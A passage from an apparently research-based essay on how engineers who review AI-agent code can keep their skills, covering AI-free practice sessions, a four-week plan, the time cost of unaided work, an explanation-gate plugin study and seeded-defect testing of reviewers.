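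Those ten minutes probably restored attention rather than building skill. In an earlier experiment in the same report, people caught more than 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves and about 32% when the software did it. They could do the job, but they did it less well once the software took over, and the drop showed after about 20 minutes. Experienced pilots also dropped, from about 70% to about 55%, and they too benefited from a manual block. The novices may also have learned something about malfunctions in their ten minutes, but learning is a less likely explanation for the pilots' improvement.

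The gains faded over the rest of the experiment. When the researchers gave another group of non-pilots two manual blocks, one in the second session and one in the third, the improvement persisted. So the effect seems to last minutes or hours, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that working without AI on Monday will make engineers more alert on Thursday.

The effect is also uncertain. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) returned the monitoring to people halfway through a similar simulation and found no significant benefit. Their study had 60 participants, and the researchers included Mouloua, who had worked on the original experiments. The original groups were small, so the true effect may be much smaller than the increase from 35% to 62%.

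Switching too often can also make performance worse. In another study in Morrison's report, people turned automated steering on and off between 3 and 10 times in 20 minutes, and a preliminary analysis found that those who switched more did worse. Switching did less harm when people chose the moment themselves than when the computer did. But Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that choosing also takes effort, and an engineer who has to decide each day whether to work unaided will often decide against it. A fixed slot avoids this, and the experiments found no advantage in more complicated schedules.

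The closest equivalent for an engineer is a review done without AI, in the middle of a run of reviews where an AI has already commented. This is an analogy, and nobody seems to have tried it on code. Watching a dial for failures is simpler than reading a diff, and a reviewer who has an AI's comments may still be doing much of the work.

### What counts as AI

Rules for AI-free sessions vary widely. Ahmad used no AI at all during his month. Turkovic forbids using AI to generate, refactor or debug code, but allows it for looking up documentation, explaining existing code and answering conceptual questions. No AI Fridays allows AI reviewers, on the grounds that people can learn from feedback on code they wrote by hand.

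Turkovic believes that stricter rules bring greater benefit, though he makes an exception for conceptual questions. The Trio trial weakly supports this exception, since the few people who used the assistant only for such questions did about as well as the people without it. But it is strange to let someone practising review ask the assistant to "explain this existing code", because explaining existing code is most of the job.

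A workable rule is that no AI tool may write, explain or judge code until the engineer has written down an answer. After that, an AI reviewer can give feedback, as No AI Fridays suggests. Engineers can use compilers, type checkers, linters, debuggers and the project's own tests throughout. These are available in real reviews, and knowing how to get answers from them is part of the skill, as Conner's colleague with the terminal showed. Ordinary documentation is fine too, but a search engine that puts an AI summary above its results breaks the rule, even if the engineer didn't mean to use AI.

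Turkovic suggests that engineers write down each question they are tempted to ask the AI during a session and look it up by hand later. The list also shows what to practise next.

### Four weeks for an engineer with 20 reviews a week

Suppose an engineer reviews four agent pull requests a day, one after another, at about 25 minutes each, which takes 8 hours 20 minutes over a five-day week. The plan below adds two things to this schedule, and its hours are estimates.

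Every day, the engineer does the second of the four reviews without AI. The manual work then starts after about 25 minutes of AI-assisted reviewing, around when the simulator participants' performance had begun to slip, and the engineer can still benefit from the practice in the two remaining reviews. The engineer reads the original request and the diff but leaves the agent's description closed, since in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues a confident description helped a faulty condition get past every model. They write down what the change should do, trace one risky path from input to output, list their findings and decide. They then open the description and the AI's comments, and add anything they missed before submitting the review. If this takes ten minutes longer than usual, it adds 50 minutes a week.

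The other part is two weekly sessions away from the review queue, both in the program whose changes the engineer approves most often.

| Week | Tuesday | Friday | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predict the output of eight short functions that agents wrote recently (45 min) | Review five small prepared changes, an unknown number with a seeded defect (45 min) | 2 h 20 min |
| 2 | Eight predictions, including any that went wrong in week 1 (45 min) | Diagnose a closed bug from the original report, with the fix hidden (45 min) | 2 h 20 min |
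| 3 | Rewrite one agent-written function from its description, then compare the two (45 min) | Review five new prepared changes (45 min) | 2 h 20 min |
| 4 | Eight predictions, including those from week 1 again (45 min) | Build a small feature by hand, with tests (2 h) | 3 h 35 min |

The plan takes 10 hours 35 minutes in total, or about 7% of four 40-hour weeks. Harsh's hour a day would take 20 hours over the same period, and a weekly no-AI day would take 32 hours. The first two weeks of Turkovic's programme alone take 64 hours. The plan is shorter because it leaves out work that a reviewer can probably delegate safely. Someone who wants to stay good at writing software, or who misses writing it, should do more.

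If an engineer in a 45-minute session has made no progress on a problem after 20 minutes, they should look at the answer, work out which step they missed, and schedule a similar problem for the next suitable session. The feature in week 4 should be something the team wants but is not waiting for. Designing it matters more than finishing it, so if the two hours run out, an agent can complete the work from the engineer's notes. The engineer can then review the agent's diff in code they know unusually well.

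A one-line log like 우병수's is enough, with a score if the exercise has one, such as six of eight predictions right, or two of three defects found with one false alarm. Four weeks of scores can show that an exercise has become too easy, but they are too few to show improvement, which takes a proper test before and after. An engineer who gets all eight predictions right twice in a row should drop that exercise and spend the time on closed bugs. One who keeps missing rules that are outside the diff should spend more time building things in that program by hand.

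## Keeping the AI off and counting the cost

A practice plan fails if the engineer turns the AI back on, and people who have agreed to work without AI often use it anyway. Shen and Tamkin saw this in the pilots for the Trio trial, their study of learning a library with and without AI. In the first pilot, with 39 participants, 35% of the no-AI group used AI, typically by copying in the instructions and pasting back the result. In the second, with 107 participants, the researchers warned people that the no-AI rule was strict, but about 25% of the no-AI group still used AI, both for the coding and for the quiz. The groups were small, so the warning may have made no difference.

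The researchers then moved to another crowd-work platform, where they could record participants' screens. In the next two pilots, with 20 people each, the recordings showed nobody in the no-AI group using AI. Because the researchers changed both the participant pool and the monitoring, it's unclear which change solved the problem. Participants may have avoided AI because someone might watch the recording, or the second platform may have had more conscientious workers.

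Crowd workers want to finish a paid task quickly, so they have more reason to cheat than an engineer who has chosen to practise, though an engineer with a deadline has a reason too.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR had a different problem, because many developers avoided the no-AI condition. Its first experiment ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would make them 20–24% faster, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026).

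In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together supplied more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

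In February 2026, METR called these data an unreliable signal of how much AI helps. More developers than before had refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long each task took.

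Withholding tasks from an experiment can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has five tasks that take four hours each by hand, and AI saves 10% on each. A sixth task takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 20, a saving of half, but if the developer withholds the sixth task, the measured saving is only 10%. Because of this effect, METR thinks the real speedup is probably larger than its estimates, though it notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias.

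These developers had a median of ten years' experience, and METR was paying them to work on their own projects. They still avoided unaided work, especially on tasks where AI would have saved the most time. One said that doing too much by hand felt like walking across a city after getting used to Uber. This reluctance is another reason to practise in a fixed slot.

### Making a session hold

The second Trio pilot suggests that a stricter rule adds little, so it makes more sense to remove the AI before starting. Some AI features appear without anyone asking for them, such as autocomplete in the editor, summaries above search results, and an AI reviewer's comments on a pull request, and these need to be switched off in advance. Engineers have to open chat assistants and command-line agents themselves, and logging out makes that a deliberate choice rather than a reflex.

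A separate editor profile like 우병수's keeps AI out of the editor only. A second browser profile can keep it out of the browser too, if it blocks the chat sites and uses a search engine that shows no AI answers. No AI Fridays also rules out "a peek or two", which it compares to a drink for someone trying to quit.

A colleague in the room or on a shared screen could replace the screen recording used in the later pilots. Conner found pair programming the most helpful part of his retreat, so the colleague may be useful in other ways too. But a second person doubles the staff time unless both are practising. Recording one's own screen takes less staff time, though a recording that nobody will watch may not deter anyone.

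The task should also be smaller than seems reasonable. In the last Trio pilot, the researchers had already cut the number of tasks from five to two, but only 60% of the people without AI finished in 35 minutes, compared with 90% of those with it. Recordings showed several people in the group without AI struggling with Python details unrelated to Trio, such as string formatting, so the researchers gave everyone hints on those details in the main trial. An engineer can keep the language's documentation open for the same reason, and spend the hour diagnosing the bug instead of trying to remember syntax.

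Sessions also need to avoid urgent work. An engineer who is on call or has a fix due that afternoon has the strongest reason to turn the AI back on, and arguably should. METR suggests that people would comply better in shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay. For the same reason, two protected 45-minute sessions seem better than a whole day without AI, when something urgent is more likely to come up.

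### What employers encourage

Few employers seem to have set aside AI-free time for engineers. The No AI Fridays site offers to list companies that adopt its weekly AI-free day, but the only entry is one the site's owner added for htmx, an open-source web library.

Other employers are still giving advice or making plans. Лубнина (2026) reports in *Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников*, in the Russian business daily Kommersant, that partners at Boston Consulting Group recommend "days without AI", modelled on school tests without a calculator. To protect its staff from "cognitive atrophy", Dropbox is considering memory exercises, attention training and puzzles, which are very different from reviewing code.

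According to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026), BCG surveyed more than 70 senior executives in June 2026. Half said critical skills were eroding in their organisations, but only one firm in ten had a plan for it. These are executives' impressions, and BCG sells advice on such problems.

There is much more evidence of pressure to use AI. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to Amazon's engineers, Terkowitz (2026) urged anyone who had not yet brought AI into their daily work to do so "as soon as possible". He called measures such as token usage (the amount of text an AI model processes) "deeply flawed", but said they still correlate well with the results that matter. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that Terkowitz also asked managers to look at the tenth of their team that uses AI least and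 find out why.

The memo does protect engineers whose work gains nothing from AI, since Terkowitz calls that "a finding, not a failing" and asks them to document it. This would not help an engineer who wants to practise without AI, because AI could do most of the work in a practice session well.

Some employers set quotas for AI use. 虎嗅网's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, describes an internet company in Shenzhen that requires more than 80% of a programmer's code to come from AI and counts a shortfall against them in quarterly reviews. Programmers there post screenshots asking why the tracking system classed their AI-written code as handwritten. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some workplaces require employees to use a set number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms.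 In an undated blog post, *Forbidden to Write Code by Hand*, an employee describes a founder's order that almost no code be written by hand, except by people with a clear reason.

An engineer at such a company can still do most of the exercises in the four-week plan. Predicting outputs, diagnosing closed bugs and looking for seeded defects add nothing to the shared code, so they don't change the percentage written by AI, and they barely reduce token use. Building a feature by hand does lower that percentage, but two hours of it a month would fit inside the 20% that the Shenzhen company allows.

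Other companies have begun to limit AI use. Bellamy (2026), in *Adobe, Amazon, and Atlassian are telling workers*, attributes this to rising costs, including one firm's bill of $15 million a month. Engineers at these companies may end up working some hours without AI, but nobody planned those hours as practice. They may also have little time to spare. Scientific American reports that engineers interviewed for a study by Multitudes, an engineering analytics company, felt pressure to get more done and seemed to be working longer hours because of it. Managers who already count on the time AI saves will be harder to persuade to give up some of it for practice.

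### What an unaided hour costs

Suppose AI cuts the time a task takes by a fraction r. A task that takes h hours by hand then takes h × (1 − r) hours with AI. An engineer who does it by hand has spent this much longer on it than necessary:

h − h × (1 − r) = h × r

An engineer who works four hours a week without AI loses 0.72 hours of AI-assisted work if r is 0.18, 2 hours if r is 0.5, and 3.6 hours if r is 0.9. However good the AI gets, r stays below 1, so the loss on any one task never exceeds the hours spent on it.

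Some studies measure how much more people produce with AI instead of how much time they save. If output is m times as high, r = 1 − 1/m, so doubling output gives r = 0.5.

The largest recent study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. Those who took up Claude Code or GitHub's command-line agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, which gives an r of about 0.19. This figure is probably too low for this purpose because the engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so it measures what command-line agents added to older AI tools. It also covers whole working weeks, including meetings and other time when nobody was coding. However, merged pull requests are only a rough measure of value, and the engineers chose whether to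 use the agents.

The evidence for an r above 0.5 is an argument by Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa applied several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output. Others at METR disagree. If agents write longer code than people do for the same job, the eightfold increase in code overstates the increase in work done.

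The only evidence for an r of 0.9 is the METR participant who avoided the 20-hour tasks. Anthropic says, based on conversations with Claude, that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%. If that means 80% less time, r is 0.8 for those tasks. Neither figure describes a typical week, but agents have improved a great deal since METR collected its data, so savings this large are probably more common now.

Using AI can also bring no savings. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days of trials at a company. The agent matched or beat unaided work on both days on only one task, which involved highly repetitive code. The developers had little experience with agents, and the gap in code quality and readability narrowed by the second day. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the research on AI assistants and found 187 measures of productivity and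 related outcomes, with a typical study using five. They concluded that the evidence supports no simple answer that holds in every setting.

| Evidence | r | Cost of four unaided hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | −0.19 | 0.76 hours gained |
| METR, late 2025, new recruits | 0.04 | 0.16 hours |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 0.18 | 0.72 hours |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, early 2026 | about 0.19 | 0.76 hours |
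| Kwa, mid-2026 | above 0.5 | more than 2 hours |
| One METR participant's avoided tasks | 0.9 | 3.6 hours |

Because r varies so much between tasks, an engineer can lose less time to practice by choosing tasks on which AI would save little. METR's participants held back the tasks on which AI would save the most, which spoiled the experiment, but doing the same is a sensible way to plan a practice session. Repetitive code takes much longer to write by hand than with AI, so a change that depends on the unwritten rules of an old codebase, which agents often miss, may be a better choice.

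The formula assumes that the unaided hours produce something the team wants. In the four-week plan, only the feature built by hand in week 4 does. The other exercises produce nothing to merge, so all the time spent on them is lost working time, whatever r is. They take up 8 hours 35 minutes of the plan's 10 hours 35 minutes, and the two hours on the feature add a loss of 2 × r hours. The total loss is about 9 hours if r is 0.18 and 10 hours 25 minutes if r is 0.9, or around 6% of four 40-hour weeks either way.

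An engineer who does ordinary work without AI one day a week loses 32 × r hours over the same period, which is under 6 hours at an r of 0.18 but 16 hours at 0.5. The no-AI day and the short exercises lose the same amount of time at an r of about 0.29. Engineers who save less than that with AI would do better to practise on real work, which also gives them far more practice. For those who save more, short exercises are the better choice.

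### What the sum leaves out

The formula applies to an engineer who does one task at a time. Someone who runs n agents in parallel, each cutting its task's time by r, has an effective saving of 1 − (1 − r)/n. With three agents and an r of 0.5, that is 0.83, so an engineer who turned every agent off for four hours would lose 3.3 hours instead of 2. In practice the loss would be smaller, because one person can't check three agents' work as fast as the agents produce it.

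An engineer can still start an agent on a long task just before a session and read the result afterwards, so the practice fills time that would otherwise be spent waiting. GitHub's agent can work for longer than most of the sessions in the plan last. Notifications need to be off, or the engineer will spend the session checking on the agent.

Extra output is also worth less when a team already has more pull requests than it can read properly, so losing a few hours of new code may do it almost no harm. Some METR participants said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. A comparison of hours doesn't capture those differences.

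The largest omission from this count is any mistake that a better-practised reviewer would catch. The engineer in the plan does about 80 reviews in four weeks. If a bug that slips through takes ten hours to find and repair, the plan makes up for the time it takes by preventing one such bug in those 80 reviews, though nobody has shown that it would. Bugs that expose customers' data do much more damage than ten lost hours, and trivial ones do much less.

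## Explaining the agent's code instead of switching it off

The exercises in the four-week plan take so much working time because they produce nothing to merge. Engineers would lose much less time if they could get the same benefit by leaving the AI on and explaining the code it writes for their real work.

Psychology research on self-explanation gives some reason to think this could work. In the research summarised in *ExplainRoute* (2026), learners who explained worked material in their own words drew more inferences from it and corrected more of their misunderstandings than learners who only studied it. Reading someone else's correct explanation did not have the same effect.

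Having engineers explain the code themselves matters because agents usually supply an explanation with it. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read short Java programs, half of them with Google's Gemini available to answer questions. A small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every few seconds, and the researchers timed how quickly the student pressed a button in response. Students responded 11.2% more slowly when they had the AI, a sign of greater mental effort, but they did not rate the work as harder. They did no better on a quiz, though most scored near the maximum either way, so it could hardly have shown a benefit. Some said they had skimmed the code or read the AI's explanation instead.

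*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) uses "epistemic debt" to mean the gap between how complex a program is and how well its developer understands it. The term plays on technical debt, the shortcuts in code that a team will have to fix later. A team can find technical debt by reading the code, but epistemic debt may go unnoticed until something breaks. In the fault-finding experiment by Oertel and colleagues, ten people admitted they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One stopped as soon as the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

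Oertel and colleagues define a similar idea, cognitive debt, relative to a task. This definition is more useful for reviewers, because an engineer may understand a program well enough to add a button but not to approve a change to how it handles payments.

### How the gate works

Sankaranarayanan built an explanation gate as a plugin for the code editor Cursor. It works like this:

1. The user asks the assistant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for code and clicks a button to put it into the program.
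2. The plugin stops any insertion that looks AI-written, which means two or more lines, or at least 50 characters, arriving at once.
3. A window asks the user to explain the code's causal logic and how it handles state updates. "State" is the data that an application keeps in memory and shows on the screen.
4. A second model, GPT-4o, grades the answer from 1 to 5. Naming one relevant feature earns a 2. Passing takes a 3, which requires explaining how the parts work together and why.
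5. If the answer passes, the code goes in. If it fails, GPT-4o asks two or three guiding questions without giving the answer away, and the user tries again.

On average, people who used the gate in Sankaranarayanan's experiment encountered it 6.6 times and needed 2.4 attempts each time. Of the rejected answers, 62% only repeated the prompt or the names of variables.

### What happened when the AI went off

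This is the experiment behind the timing-bug figures that *Knowledge Markers* cites. It had 78 participants, about two-thirds undergraduates and the rest recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They could write a loop and a function in JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a JavaScript library for building web interfaces. They had 90 minutes to build a React application in which students log in, browse courses, enrol and get a warning if two courses clash. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 people to work by hand, 26 to use the assistant freely and 26 to use it with the gate.

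Everyone then lost access to AI, and Sankaranarayanan planted a fault in the part of each program that enrols a student:

```javascript
// Working version
const res = await fetch('/enroll');
if (res.ok) { updateUI(); } else { rollback(); }

// After the fault
const res = fetch('/enroll');
updateUI();
```

In the working version, `await` makes the program wait for the server's reply. The program then shows the course as added, or undoes the change if the server refused (the rollback). The faulty version shows the course as added immediately, even if the server refuses. On a slow connection, the course can appear and then vanish when the student refreshes the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

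| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Requirements finished | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Average score on 12 automated tests | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Repaired the fault | 18 of 26 (69.2%) | 6 of 26 (23.1%) | 16 of 26 (61.5%) |
| 95% interval for the repair rate | 50% to 83% | 11% to 42% | 43% to 78% |

The intervals in the last row are not in Sankaranarayanan's paper. They come from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. For a rate p among n people, with z = 1.96, the interval is:

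(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 16/26 and n = 26, this gives 0.60 ± 0.175, or 43% to 78%.

A similar calculation for the differences shows what the experiment can support. The gate group's repair rate was 38 points higher than the unrestricted group's, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 59 points. So the gate very likely helped, though perhaps only modestly. The gate group's rate was 8 points below that of the people who worked by hand, but the true difference could be anything from 31 points worse to 17 points better. The experiment therefore can't show that explaining code is as good as writing it. (The published counts give a chi-square of 12.7 for the three groups, not the 13.8 in the paper, but the result is significant either way.)

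The gate users took about 16 minutes, or a third, longer than the unrestricted group to build the application and scored about the same on the tests.

Sankaranarayanan also calculates each group's epistemic debt by subtracting its repair rate from its average test score. That gives 69.3 points for unrestricted AI, 27.6 for the gate and −4.0 for working by hand. These numbers mean little, because they subtract a percentage of people from a program's test score. For example, a group that built and repaired nothing would have a debt of zero.

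### How far the result reaches

The comparison between the two AI groups is the sound part of the experiment. Sankaranarayanan assigned the gate at random, gave both groups the same assistant, and checked that both had a working enrolment feature before breaking it.

However, the gate's question was very close to the test, since it was about how the code handled state updates and the planted fault was in a state update. In Sankaranarayanan's sample answers for the grading scale, the one that earns a 3 explains that `await` makes the application wait for the database before updating the list, and the one that earns a 5 describes the rollback. The fault removed both the `await` and the rollback. Nearly two-thirds of the gate users who fixed the fault said they knew where to look only because of the gate. They might have done much worse on a fault in the code that detects clashing courses.

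The group that worked by hand is a poor benchmark. Its members finished 42% of the requirements, and Sankaranarayanan does not report checking that they had a working enrolment feature. An unfinished application has less code to search, which makes the repair easier, but people who never built the rollback can't recognise that it has been removed. They had also worked 40 minutes longer than the unrestricted group when the repair began, so they may have been more tired. Some may have used AI, as people did in the Trio pilots, since Sankaranarayanan relied on warnings about pasted text and reviewed only a tenth of the screen recordings.

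Sankaranarayanan accepts that the gate's friction may have helped by itself, regardless of what people wrote in the window. Adding a third AI group that had to wait two minutes before each insertion would have tested this.

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence. In a study of 82 students on a data structures course, the researchers tested seven ways of making students work before they could use AI-written code. After four practice tasks, the students wrote two similar programs without AI. One group, which had to retype the AI's code line by line, took 73% longer than students who were just given the code, and the researchers list retyping among the techniques associated with lower scores. So delay alone probably does not teach much.

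But none of the other techniques significantly improved scores either, including answering questions about the code before using it, which is the closest to the gate. Students did best when they had to work out each step before the AI revealed the line of code for it. They averaged 58.3 points, compared with 31.5 for students who were given the code, but each group had only about ten people and the difference could be chance. In a second study with 42 students, the advantage disappeared (55.0 against 57.6). Students' confidence did match their later performance slightly better with this technique (a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.16 for students who were given the code).

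These results may be consistent with Sankaranarayanan's, because the studies measured different abilities. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested whether students could write new programs, while Sankaranarayanan tested whether people could repair a program they had just built. Explaining a piece of code may mostly help people understand that code.

The repair task also came right after the building task, whereas reviewers often return to code months later. Bergh and Vassar found that the recall gap between their ChatGPT and web search groups lasted two days, so an advantage can persist, but they did not test a gate.

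All the participants were novices. Sankaranarayanan warns that the gate might only slow down experts, who already know how this kind of code behaves, and suggests easing its demands as the user improves. Experienced engineers might still benefit when the code is in an unfamiliar system.

### Getting past the gate

The plugin blocks the obvious workarounds, but not all of them. It undoes direct edits to the file and intercepts attempts to save, including Cursor's own command for keeping a changed file.

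The easiest way around the check is to ask another AI for the explanation and paste it in. The grader receives only the text, and Sankaranarayanan describes no safeguard against this. A user could also bring in the code one short line at a time, staying under the 50-character limit.

Someone who doesn't want to cheat outright can still avoid thinking by relying on the grader's hints, since each rejected answer brings new ones. In one technique that Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested, the AI planted errors in the code and gave hints for finding them, and a student complained that the hints became "straight-up corrections". If the question is always the same, users may also notice after a few rounds that they can pass with a stock answer, saying that one thing waits for another to prevent a third.

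Sankaranarayanan describes one participant who gamed the gate with explanations that mostly restated the code. This participant still built an application that scored 82% on the tests, but then failed to repair the fault. Nobody knows how common this would be among engineers with deadlines. In the experiment, 72% of the participants who used the gate at first called it annoying or an obstacle, and an engineer who feels that way can usually uninstall a plugin.

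Predictions may be harder to fake than explanations. The gate could require the engineer to predict what a student will see if the server rejects the enrolment, instead of explaining how the code handles state updates. The engineer writes down the prediction, then runs the program to check it. This doesn't need a grader, and a stock phrase won't work. An engineer could still ask an AI for the answer, so the best protection may be a colleague who asks follow-up questions in person.

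### Agents that teach, and assistants that hold back

A gate interrupts the engineer every time. *Agents That Teach*, a July 2026 proposal from the consulting company Accenture, describes SHIELD, a system meant to teach without interrupting. The coding agent records what it changed, why, what alternatives it considered and how confident it was. Other agents compare the concepts in the change with a map of what the engineer already knows. If a concept seems new to the engineer, the system queues a question, which the engineer can answer at any time. A poor answer leads to a short lesson and then another question to check that the lesson worked.

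In the example, an agent changes a program's retries of failed payment messages so that the program waits longer after each failure and adds a random delay. SHIELD prompts the developer to explain the main idea behind the change, rates the answer partly right and offers a short lesson on the pattern.

The Accenture team has built a prototype but has not yet tested it with users. The design has two weaknesses for the engineers discussed here. Questions that people can answer at any time are easy to ignore, especially for an engineer with a long review queue. SHIELD can also build its first map from the developer's past code, assuming that the developer knows whatever appears in it, so it would miss that an engineer had forgotten how their five-year-old code works. The system would therefore be better at helping people learn new things than at detecting skill decay.

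Some commercial tools already have simpler versions. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Claude Code has a Learning style that leaves small but important pieces of the program for the user to write, and ChatGPT has a study mode that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says a style is only instructions to the model and guarantees nothing. Unlike a gate, it can't stop the user from asking for the missing piece.

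Engineers can also ask the AI only about concepts and write the code themselves, an approach the Trio trial weakly supports. InfoQ (2026) describes a ten-week study by Jošt and colleagues of 32 undergraduates learning React. Students who used AI more for writing and debugging code tended to get lower final grades, possibly because weaker students needed more help with their code. Using AI for explanations was not significantly linked to lower grades.

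In *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues built an assistant that discusses concepts but refuses to write solutions. Nineteen students solved one problem alone, a second with the assistant and a third alone. The novices passed more tests on the third problem than on the first, but the gain was not statistically significant. The study had no control group, and all three problems were on the same topic, so practice alone could explain the improvement.

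The best evidence for limiting what the assistant will write is the web-game study by Balepur and colleagues, in which the chatbot group understood their programs better than the agent group. But the chatbot group had to write most of the code themselves, so this approach gives up much of the time an agent saves and suits a practice session better than a normal working day.

The timing of the question may matter too. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four professional engineers use an agent to write a script for spreadsheets. They paid close attention while planning, then lost interest as the agent worked. Afterwards none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did. Four people are too few to settle the matter, but the result favours asking engineers to write down what they expect before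 the agent starts, while they are still paying attention. They would then have something to compare the result with, as the experienced reviewers observed by Gonçalves and colleagues did.

### Which abilities each approach preserves

A gate could fail on the function that lists unpaid invoices. Suppose the engineer who requested it explains that `start = page * size` skips the entries on earlier pages, so that the function returns the next fifty. This describes how the parts work together and would probably earn a 3. But page numbers begin at 1, so the engineer has explained the bug without noticing it. The gate requires an explanation of why the code works, which assumes that it does. The missing access check is even easier to overlook, because the engineer can explain every line on the screen without mentioning it.

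The table compares a gate with AI-free sessions. Only the effects attributed to a named experiment were measured, and none of those experiments tested code review.

| What a reviewer needs | Explanation gate | AI-free session |
|---|---|---|
| General programming skill | Probably little, since the user neither writes code nor diagnoses faults. Kazemitabaar and colleagues found no significant gain in writing similar programs | Practises it directly, if the session includes tracing and diagnosis |
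| Knowledge of a language or library | Some, when the question covers an unfamiliar feature | Better supported for new material, by the Trio trial |
| Code understanding | The best-supported benefit, from Sankaranarayanan's repair task, and it covers every change that goes through the gate | Only for the parts of the program that the engineer works on |
| Alertness | Forces a closer look at each change, until the answers become routine | In the flight simulator, short spells of manual work helped, but the effect faded |

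A gate and an AI-free session therefore seem to serve different purposes. The gate suits an engineer who directs an agent in one codebase all day and is losing track of what the code does. It won't give that engineer practice at finding a fault from its symptoms, so the AI-free sessions on closed bugs would still be worth keeping.

A gate could also help the next person who reads the change, because an engineer who has had to explain it can answer questions about it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 47 of the 158 people who explained why AI-written pull requests are harder to approve mentioned the lack of an accountable author who could explain or defend the code. If the engineer attaches the written explanation to the pull request, the reviewer should leave the explanation closed at first, like the agent's description in the four-week plan.

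The gate users spent a median of 14.2 minutes on explanations, or about two minutes each time. At that rate, an engineer with 20 reviews a week would spend about 43 minutes explaining changes, close to the 50 minutes that the four-week plan adds for one unaided review a day. But many agent pull requests are much larger than the blocks of code in the experiment, and a two-minute explanation of a 600-line change would leave most of it unexamined. It would make more sense to explain only the riskiest path through each change, and to choose that path before reading the agent's summary.

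## Testing whether practice makes better reviewers

None of the experiments on gates and AI-free work tested reviewing, so a team that wants to know whether its sessions improve reviewing will have to test that itself. The most direct way is a seeded-defect test, in which reviewers read a set of changes, some containing a planted flaw, and the team counts how many flaws each reviewer finds.

The team should pick half of its engineers at random to do the sessions, then give everyone the same test. Testing everyone before and after isn't enough, because reviewers can get better or worse over a few months for other reasons. The other engineers could spend those hours reviewing real changes with extra care. Agarwal and colleagues propose that careful reviewing is itself good practice, so this comparison would show whether turning the AI off adds anything.

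### Choosing the flaws

The planted flaws should resemble the mistakes agents make. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that functional and stability bugs are the most common kinds. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, describes a tendency to fail quietly, as in this example:

```python
def exchange_rate(currency):
    try:
        return fetch_rate(currency)
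    except Exception:
        return 1.0
```

If the service that supplies exchange rates goes down, the function returns 1.0, and the program treats a yen as worth a dollar. Any test that runs while the service is up will pass.

Some textbook flaws are less suitable for the test. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found hardcoded passwords or other credentials in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's.

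Bugs planted through small edits, such as swapping a plus for a minus, may be too easy to find. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested how well 12 AI models judge code that describes computer chips. On the same 42 designs, the models missed real bugs written by other AI models in 28 of 504 judgments, but missed planted one-step edits in only 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that the edits are easier to spot because each changes one visible symbol, while a real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. That explanation would also apply to human reviewers, but the study did not include any.

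*BugPilot* (2025) found that an agent told to write bugs produced ones that were less varied and much simpler than real bugs. Asking the agent to add a feature, and keeping the attempts that accidentally broke existing functions, produced harder bugs. A team can do the same with features from its own backlog. It could also run its AI reviewer on the results and keep mostly the flaws that the AI misses, since those are the ones people need to catch.

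Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real. Mahmud removed six of 120 supposedly faulty designs because their code was correct and had failed only through quirks of the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the models seemed to miss.

### Hiding the answers

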